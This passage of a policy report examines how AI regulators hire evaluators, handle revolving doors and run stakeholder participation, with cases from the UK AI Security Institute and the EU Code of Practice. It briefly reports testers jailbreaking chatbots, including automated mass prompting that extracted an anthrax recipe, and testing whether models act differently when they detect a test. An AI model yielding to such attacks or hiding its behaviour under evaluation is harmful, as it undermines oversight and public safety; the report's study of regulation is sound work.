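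Existing agencies are a better guide to the type of staff an AI regulator needs than to the total number. More than 70 percent of the staff on the FDA's auditing teams are technical specialists, because the agency assesses complicated products itself. Agencies that mainly oversee private auditors can rely more on generalists. A government that chose private auditors for AI could therefore hire fewer scientists, but would still need some to recheck the auditors' work.

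### The UK institute: skill without legal power

The UK has gone further than most countries in building a technical team. Its AI Security Institute is part of a government department, and the institute's evaluators come from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. They test whether models can help with cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons, whether chatbots can manipulate people, and whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test.

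The institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. When The New York Times visited in May 2026, the institute's team had recently broken through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. It was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos model, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

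But the institute depends on companies' cooperation at every stage. It doesn't receive information about how they train their models. When it finds a weakness, it tells the company, which decides what to do. In a House of Lords debate recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, one member said that the institute had found ways around the safeguards of Fable 5 and Mythos before launch, including some that could reveal how to make dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model "regardless". The minister confirmed that the institute had tested both models before launch. Anthropic may have fixed the weaknesses or judged them minor, but the institute could not have ordered it to delay the release.

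A developer can also withhold a model, a problem that hiring more evaluators would not solve. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* mentions a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute.

The government has resisted giving the institute binding powers. Asked about this in October 2025, a minister said that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems "at the point of use" (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). Another minister repeated the policy in the House of Commons in May 2026, in a debate reproduced by Westminster Brief. Regulating at the point of use makes sense for a tool that sorts job applications, but it works badly for a model that can break into computer networks, because the attacker isn't a regulated business.

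The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* describes media reports of another plan, a bill that would make companies' voluntary commitments binding and move the government's AI institute to arm's length from ministers. In July 2026, the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group, called for a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models and set conditions for their release, according to MLex's summary of its report, *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

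The prime minister, Andy Burnham, moved a little closer to this on 30 November, when he told a parliamentary committee that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, and could work inside the companies (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). He had just received a letter in which the institute warned that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. Burnham presented his ideas as principles for international talks and did not announce a bill.

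*Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the institute's founding document, promised "technical tools for governance and regulation". The UK now has many of these tools but no regulator to use them on developers. If Parliament creates one, it should let the regulator commission tests from the institute, because the two would otherwise compete for the same few hundred people.

### Pay and hiring rules

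The AI Office, by contrast, has strong legal powers but low pay. The top of its salary range for senior technical staff is below the bottom of the UK institute's. The gap in take-home pay is probably smaller, because EU officials pay an EU tax instead of national income tax and many get an allowance for living abroad. But METR and the developers still pay far more.

Matching METR's pay would mean raising all 36 members of the evaluation unit from $109,000 to $340,000. This would cost about $8.3 million a year, a small sum next to a single fine, which could exceed $1 billion. But the Commission's pay grades apply to all its officials, so lawmakers would have to approve a special scale for AI specialists and defend it to the rest of the staff.

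A regulator probably doesn't need to match developers' pay. Below its most senior level, the UK institute pays up to £145,000 (about $195,000), yet many of its staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. This is encouraging, but it covers only the people who took the job. Those who chose a developer instead might have been better evaluators, or might have joined the institute for £250,000.

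US financial regulation has a precedent for special pay. The Government Accountability Office reported that about a third of the SEC's staff left between 1998 and 2000, and in 2002 Congress allowed the agency to pay salaries comparable to those at the banking regulators. An AI regulator would need a larger increase, because the gap between public and private pay is wider in AI.

Better pay wouldn't fix slow hiring. *Regulating AI Agents* cites reporting that lengthy recruitment, internal paperwork and pressure to balance the nationalities of staff have made it harder for the AI Office to fill posts, including leadership roles. A good engineer who waits six months for an offer will usually have taken another job. Faster hiring might be the best first step, because it costs almost nothing.

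Short stays add to the problem. Some of the UK institute's staff call their work a "tour of duty", which suggests they plan to leave. If evaluators stay for two years on average, a team of 40 has to hire 20 people a year. If each new evaluator needs three months to become useful, the team loses five person-years of work each year and does the work of 35 trained evaluators.

### Secondments, contractors and automation

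Developers could lend staff to the regulator, which would give it up-to-date knowledge faster than a training course. Stein and colleagues suggest that government testing teams could include senior representatives of the developer. But a seconded engineer expects to return to the company and so, like Boeing's delegated employees, has a reason to please it. Secondees could safely build testing tools or explain how training works, but they shouldn't judge models from their employer or its competitors.

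Burnham's idea of placing experts inside the companies reverses the arrangement. The public pays the experts while they learn how the developer works, so they are more like the NRC's resident inspectors than secondees.

Contracted evaluators could handle peaks in the workload. Stein and colleagues recommend a pool of accredited experts whom the regulator can call on under contracts agreed in advance. This avoids government pay scales, though the regulator would still pay the higher salaries through the contractor's fees. The pool would also add fewer experts than it appears to, because regulators would share the same contractors. METR has 30 staff, so if the AI Office, CAISI and the UK institute all hired it in the same month, most of those agencies would have to wait.

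It matters who hires the contractor. Liam Byrne, the member of Parliament who published the transcript, told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. There may have been good security reasons, but if the regulator had commissioned the evaluation, it could have read the full version and decided what to publish.

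Automation already does part of the testing. The New York Times watched four of the UK institute's experts try to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. When the chatbot refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it gave them a recipe. If automation cut the testing time per release from four weeks to two, the starting case above would need 20 evaluators instead of 40.

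But a person still has to judge whether the recipe would work, and an algorithm can't interview an employee or defend a result in court. Automated testing also needs a lot of computing power. The AI Office has not made clear how it will get this, and renting it from a commercial cloud company could expose sensitive data. The UK's new AI biosecurity lab, which is separate from the institute, will get up to £200 million in credits for using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Such credits may be harmless for a research lab, but a regulator shouldn't rely on free computing or model access that a developer could withdraw after a bad result.

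### Moving to a developer afterwards

An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer might go easy on it, though the evidence on other regulators is mixed. In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) studied 336 SEC lawyers and 284 civil cases about misleading accounts. The prospect of a job at a private law firm generally seemed to make the lawyers enforce more aggressively, probably because a tough case shows their skill. The researchers also found some signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington.

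By contrast, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found that examiners at the US patent office granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. Neither study is an experiment, but the difference makes sense because a law firm wants someone who wins cases, whereas a company applying for a patent benefits directly from a friendly decision.

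An AI evaluator who decides whether a model is safe to release is more like the patent examiner, and has only a handful of likely employers in the industry. An investigator who builds a case against a developer is more like the SEC lawyer. So the regulator should worry most about the evaluators, who are also the hardest people to hire.

A long ban on joining any developer would make hiring even harder. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, in *Closing the Revolving Door*, found that the salaries of US federal employees cluster just below the threshold that triggers restrictions on their later work. Some officials apparently give up pay to avoid those restrictions. An engineer choosing between the AI Office and a developer could avoid such a ban by choosing the developer.

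Rules about financial interests also make hiring harder. Ian Hogarth, who co-founded the UK institute and now chairs it, sold a stake in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 its value looked likely to reach $900 billion. He was right to sell, because nobody should test a company whose shares they own. But many of the best candidates hold shares in a developer, and some won't sell.

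The people who set a regulator's budget and powers also move to industry. Rishi Sunak created the UK institute as prime minister and later became a senior adviser to Anthropic. *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* states that he had made many decisions affecting the AI sector. In a letter published by UK Parliament, a House of Commons committee raised concerns about a global lobbying job for Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister. Restrictions that covered only technical staff would not apply to either man.

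A narrower rule would protect the regulator with less harm to hiring. Evaluators would have to report any job talks with a developer and immediately stop working on its models. After leaving, they could join a developer but couldn't deal with their former colleagues on its behalf for a year or two. The regulator could also have someone else recheck a departing evaluator's most recent approvals. This would take a few person-weeks and make it much riskier for an evaluator to do a developer a favour.

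## Who takes part, and what surveys and consultations show about their influence

A regulator that can't hire enough specialists has to get information from outsiders, and the developers it regulates usually have the most. Governments now invite almost everyone else to comment on AI rules too. But few people outside industry have the resources to follow a technical negotiation for months, and an invitation to comment gives them no power over the result.

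### Five degrees of participation

| Degree | Example | What the regulator must do in return | Who usually has the time and expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being consulted | Commenting on a US agency's proposed rule | Consider the comments | Companies, trade associations, universities |
| Advising | The EU's AI Act Advisory Forum | Usually nothing | People whose employers pay for their time |
| Holding a vote | A seat on FINRA's board | Accept the result, within the board's powers | Industry staff and a few funded specialists |
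| Complaining or suing | Challenging a reactor licence at a hearing | Answer, sometimes before a judge | Groups with lawyers |
| Funding the body | Paying fees to it | Nothing on paper | Developers and governments |

More formal power doesn't always bring more influence. A developer that comments on a rule but has no vote may sway a regulator more than a charity that has one, if the developer has the only data about its model. A funder has the most influence when its payments are voluntary.

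In 1969 the planner Sherry Arnstein ranked public participation as a ladder, with manipulation at the bottom and citizen control at the top. Most efforts to involve the public in AI reach only the rungs for informing and consulting, according to *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026). The paper also distinguishes a duty on an agency from a right that a person can enforce. A North Carolina document, for example, directs state agencies to notify people whom the state's own AI systems may affect, but it expressly creates no enforceable right, so a person who isn't notified has no claim under it.

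Even a seat on a committee that writes the rules is of little use to a group that can't send anyone. The committee drafting technical standards for the EU's AI Act is formally open to academics and civil society, but *Regulating AI Agents* reports that many lack the resources to join or don't know that they can. Civil society organisations made up 9 percent of its members in January 2025, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025).

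### How the EU drafted its code of practice

The best-documented case of participation in frontier AI rules is the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which explains how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to write it as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, one each on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and governance. By the European Commission's count, the process had more than 1,400 participants, and the experts received over 1,600 written submissions and feedback from 40 workshops.

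Nearly 1,000 people attended the online opening on 30 September 2024. In each of the three rounds that followed, the experts published a draft, the working groups discussed it online, participants sent written comments, and the experts revised the text.

Developers could do all of that and also had their own workshops with the experts. The first was on 23 October, three weeks before the first draft, and followed the Chatham House rule, under which people can repeat what they heard but not who said it, according to the European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024). According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024), the draft drew on that workshop and on an open written consultation. Everyone else could send written views before the experts started writing, but only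 developers had a workshop to discuss theirs.

Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, investigated the process in April 2025 using interviews with insiders and confidential lobbying papers. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* reports that the developers' workshops included 15 American companies, nearly half of those invited. About 350 other organisations had no access to them. In the working groups, these organisations had to submit questions in advance through an app. Other participants voted on the questions, and the AI Office normally took the top ten. During the meetings, participants could react with emojis but couldn't unmute themselves or type comments.

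Some participants couldn't get a list of who else was in their group. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council wrote down the names on the screen and looked them up afterwards to find allies. Many civil society organisations had only one or two people to follow the whole process. They got their own workshop only after the third draft. According to a participant from the rights group Article 19, the organisers said at that point that only minor changes were still possible.

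The Commission rejected the criticism. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that nobody had been favoured and that everyone could take part "through the same channels" (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). But the channels were not the same, because the Commission's own invitation offered developers dedicated workshops in addition to the meetings open to everyone. The Commission had a sensible reason for this, since the code was mainly for developers. It also promised to give all participants the minutes, but the campaigners' sources said it didn't.

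Google made the opposite complaint, telling the Commission that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" developers. Developers were outnumbered, but a few dozen people who can talk to the authors may have at least as much influence as a thousand who can vote on questions in an app.

Because there were so many submissions, whoever summarised them also gained influence. At half an hour each, reading all 1,600 would take 800 hours, or about 62 hours for each of the 13 experts if they split the work. The Commission hired consultants to help, and insiders told the campaigners that the consultants reviewed or summarised written comments. One of the firms, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Euronews (2025) reported in June that the campaigners were taking this alleged conflict of interest to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Publishing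 the submissions beside the summaries would let participants check for distortion, which a business tie alone doesn't prove.

### What changed, and who signed

The second draft, in December 2024, divided risks into those developers had to assess and those they only had to consider. Google and Microsoft both argued, in identical wording, that large-scale illegal discrimination belonged in the second group. The third draft moved it there. It also weakened the copyright rules. Developers no longer had to carry out "due diligence" on datasets they got from others and only had to make reasonable efforts to get information about them.

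This partly meets Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, because the companies wanted the changes, lobbied for them and got them. It is harder to show that the lobbying caused the changes or that they harmed the public. The experts could have moved discrimination for legal reasons, because the Act defines systemic risk as specific to the most advanced capabilities, and much weaker models can also discriminate. The US government was also attacking the EU's digital rules at the time.

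Developers didn't get everything they wanted. The final code, published on 10 July 2025, requires them to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It also calls for independent evaluators for the riskiest models, with exceptions, such as when developers can't find anyone qualified. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* reports that industry groups largely still thought the code too restrictive, while safety advocates thought its drafters had deferred too much to the companies. Each side had a reason to complain whatever the code contained, so their complaints don't show that it was balanced.

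Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

The developers' power to refuse to sign the code probably gave them more influence than their extra workshops did. The code is voluntary, so the Commission needed their signatures, and Meta and Google had both cast doubt on whether they would sign. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access as the drafting neared its end. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders, whose signature was not needed, left after the third draft because the draft contained no concrete measure to protect access to reliable information, according to Eunews. The drafting continued without the group.

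The Commission, for its part, could threaten to impose common rules if the code proved inadequate. It could have used this threat better by publishing an outline of those rules before negotiations began. Developers would then have been negotiating improvements to a known alternative, and would have gained less by refusing to sign.

Outsiders could still complain after the code was finished. A member of the European Parliament objected that the code let developers skip some of the energy records that the Act requires. The Commission replied that it could only judge the code as a whole, so the member complained to the European Ombudsman. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*. The Ombudsman can make the Commission explain itself but can't rewrite the code.

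### The Advisory Forum

The AI Act also created a permanent body for stakeholders, the Advisory Forum. The Commission chose its 174 appointed members from more than 700 applicants, according to FRA (2026), the EU's fundamental rights agency. FRA is one of five permanent members, along with the EU's cybersecurity agency and three standards organisations. The appointed members serve for two years, and the Forum must meet at least twice a year and publish an annual report (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Advisory Forum*).

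The Forum started late. Applications closed in September 2025, but the Commission didn't announce the members until June 2026. In an April letter published by ECNL (2026), a nonprofit that works on civil society law, civil society groups and researchers complained that the AI Office had not told them enough about the delay. Meanwhile, the EU was negotiating the AI Omnibus and preparing guidelines on high-risk systems without the Forum's advice.

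At its second meeting, on 16 November 2026, the Forum adopted its rules of procedure and elected two co-chairs to two-year terms. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe represents non-commercial members, and Catarina Santos Nunes of the Portuguese AI company Starkdata represents commercial ones. The AI Office briefed members on its enforcement work, and they discussed whether to advise on AI companions or AI agents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

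The two sides have equal weight in running the Forum, through its co-chairs, but not in its membership. Only 36 of the 174 members represent registered non-profits, according to ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026). If the appointed members voted by simple majority, those 36 would need 52 others to vote with them. This count of non-profit members is only a rough measure of who speaks for the public, since a trade association can be a non-profit and a university researcher may be independent of industry.

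The Forum can advise the Commission and representatives of national governments on standards and on how to apply the Act. It can't demand a developer's documents, start an investigation, or make the Commission follow its advice. The Scientific Panel has more power, because it can send the AI Office a formal alert about a dangerous model.

Companies that signed the code have a separate Signatory Taskforce. The European Commission's *AI Advisory Forum* page mentions the taskforce's fourth meeting, while the Forum has met twice. Signatories need somewhere to ask how the code applies to them, but their questions can shape how the AI Office interprets it. An easy improvement would be to let the Forum's co-chairs observe taskforce meetings, except when members discuss security secrets.

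### Whose comments change American rules

US agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and consider them before issuing the final version. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reviews decades of political science research on whether this process makes a difference. Early studies found little sign that business had disproportionate influence. Later studies, with more data, found that agencies respond to comments and that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, have more effect on final rules than others.

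Agencies may also discuss a comment without acting on it. Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations of comments came with no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies cite comments partly to build a record they can defend in court. A group whose comment is cited therefore may not have influenced the rule.

The content of a comment seems to matter. In a survey of 115 former officials of the Environmental Protection Agency, respondents said they valued data and technical recommendations. Another study found that mass campaigns, in which many people send nearly the same letter, had little measurable influence on final rules. Both findings point to an advantage for organisations that can pay an expert to write their comments.

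Tran and colleagues then looked at AI specifically. They collected 13,698 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information from ten federal agencies. They excluded 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, mostly from individuals, as well as duplicates and unreadable files. They then used a language model to find every source the commenters cited in the remaining 2,664.

Comments from universities and civil society organisations cited more than twice as many sources as business comments of the same length. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Self-citation was common in every kind of organisation, but 38 commenters accounted for 55 percent of it.

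Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that companies use public comments alone to overwhelm regulators with technical evidence. But counting citations may miss what makes a company's comment useful. A developer might cite no research but describe how its own model failed a test, which could be more informative to the regulator than a review of fifty papers. The study also didn't measure how regulators used the comments, and companies can argue their position through lobbying and private meetings too.

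A small consultation can be more balanced. California's expert group received over 60 responses to the draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, and academia, industry and civil society each sent at least a quarter of them. The group published a summary of these responses and explained how it had used them, so readers can judge whether the final report favoured one side.

### What experts say about influence

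Much lobbying leaves no public record, so researchers also ask people who have watched it. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with current and former congressional staff, academics, and experts at think tanks and other civil society groups, mostly in the United States. None of the interviewees then worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. The researchers showed each interviewee a list of ways that industry can influence policy and asked which were most relevant to AI.

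| Way of influencing policy | Interviews that identified it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Direct advocacy | 13 |
| Influencing academics | 10 |
| Managing the information policymakers receive | 9 |
| Prestige among policymakers | 7 |
| Influencing the media | 7 |

These numbers measure which methods experts notice, not how well the methods work. Showing people a list also prompts them to mention what is on it. Most interviewees didn't think US policy on general-purpose AI had been captured at that point. They worried mainly that industry would get weak rules or none, rather than strict rules that shut out competitors. They said much less about how companies might influence enforcement once rules exist, which is now the more urgent question in the EU and California.

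For *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) asked experts what they wanted from European AI governance and what they expected to get. They invited 203 people, and 29 answered at least one of two questionnaires between April and June 2024. The method, a Policy Delphi, uses repeated questionnaires to bring out disagreements. Respondents rated statements from 1 (very undesirable or unlikely) to 5 (very desirable or likely).

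| Statement | Average desirability | Average probability |
|---|---|---|
| The EU will establish new ways to participate, such as citizen panels | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| Robust global AI governance will exist by the end of the decade | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| The AI Office will become a powerful, well-resourced agency within five years | 3.9 | 3.2 |

When the experts ranked five priorities for AI governance, citizen participation came last, though by a small margin. One respondent explained that participation is important, but that having institutions it can feed into is even more so. When asked what would keep the EU's rules effective as the technology changes, 12 of 18 respondents gave the top score to enforcement resources for the AI Office and national authorities, far more than gave it to any other option.

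Only three of the 29 respondents worked in industry, which could help explain why 80 percent of those asked opposed continuing to rely on self-regulation. The finding about resources is less likely to depend on the mix of respondents, because companies that follow the rules also benefit when a regulator catches those that don't. The experts answered before the AI Office had any powers over developers, so their forecasts of its strength are out of date.

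### What the public wants

In spring 2025, Gallup asked about 3,000 American adults whether the priority should be keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, or developing AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9 percent chose speed. Gallup didn't specify who would enforce the rules, so the results don't show whether people would prefer a federal agency, their state or an industry-funded body.

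Elections may give the public more influence than surveys or consultations. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, partly because of concerns about AI and data centres, according to voter surveys cited by the Financial Times. But voting for a party gives people very little say in how an agency should test a model for biological risks.

### Does participation improve enforcement?

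Taking part in a regulator's decisions can make people more willing to accept them, even if the decisions are no better. To find out whether taking part improves enforcement, researchers have to compare how many breaches a regulator finds or prevents with and without outside participation.

In an experiment outside AI, published in 2007, the economist Benjamin Olken studied more than 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money. Telling villages that government auditors would definitely check the project reduced missing spending by about 8 percentage points. Inviting more villagers to the meetings where officials accounted for the money had little effect on average, so in this case public participation was a poor substitute for professional audits.

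A later experiment in China had more encouraging results. Mark Buntaine and colleagues (2024) arranged for citizens to complain about randomly chosen factories that had broken pollution limits. Public complaints to the regulator on social media substantially reduced violations, while private complaints had a smaller effect. Regulators also worked harder on a public complaint when the researchers added likes and shares to it.

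The complaints in China concerned specific violations that citizens could see in published pollution data. Outsiders rarely have comparable evidence about a frontier model. A watchdog group can notice that a developer released a model without a promised safeguard, as the Midas Project said OpenAI had done, but it can't tell whether the developer skipped a test. On this evidence, publishing which tests each developer has run, and letting anyone complain publicly about missing ones, would do more for enforcement than adding members to an advisory body.

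This is still an inference from evidence about roads and factories. No study has yet compared AI regulators with and without outside participation, and there are too few AI regulators for a convincing comparison. The AI Office could start collecting evidence by giving outside experts a random half of the safety reports it receives, with dangerous details removed. It could then record how often the experts find a problem that its staff missed, and how much staff time the experts' false alarms waste.

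### Delay, leaks and token seats

Participation takes time. The code was due by 2 May 2025 and came out about ten weeks late, leaving developers barely three weeks before their duties began. Consultation probably caused some of this delay, but so did disputes that would have arisen anyway. In an emergency, a regulator should be able to stop a release without consulting anyone first, and it can ask outsiders afterwards whether the decision was right.

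Leaks are more harmful for frontier AI than for most industries, because test results can help attackers. But in the case of the code, a leak helped the public by showing that Google and Microsoft had asked for the same change in the same words. A regulator could keep dangerous technical findings secret and still publish who asked for each change to a rule, something the Chatham House rule made difficult.

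Token seats cost little, but they let an agency claim to have consulted the public without learning anything from it. They also take up the time of the few people who could otherwise check developers' claims. Paying outsiders, as Ayres and Braithwaite proposed, would help. Funding two full-time specialists at each of five civil society groups, at €150,000 a person, would cost the EU €1.5 million a year. The groups would need several years of funding and a guarantee that the Commission couldn't withdraw it in response to criticism. The Commission should also have to reply in writing to the Forum's advice within a fixed time, so that members could tell whether they had changed anything.
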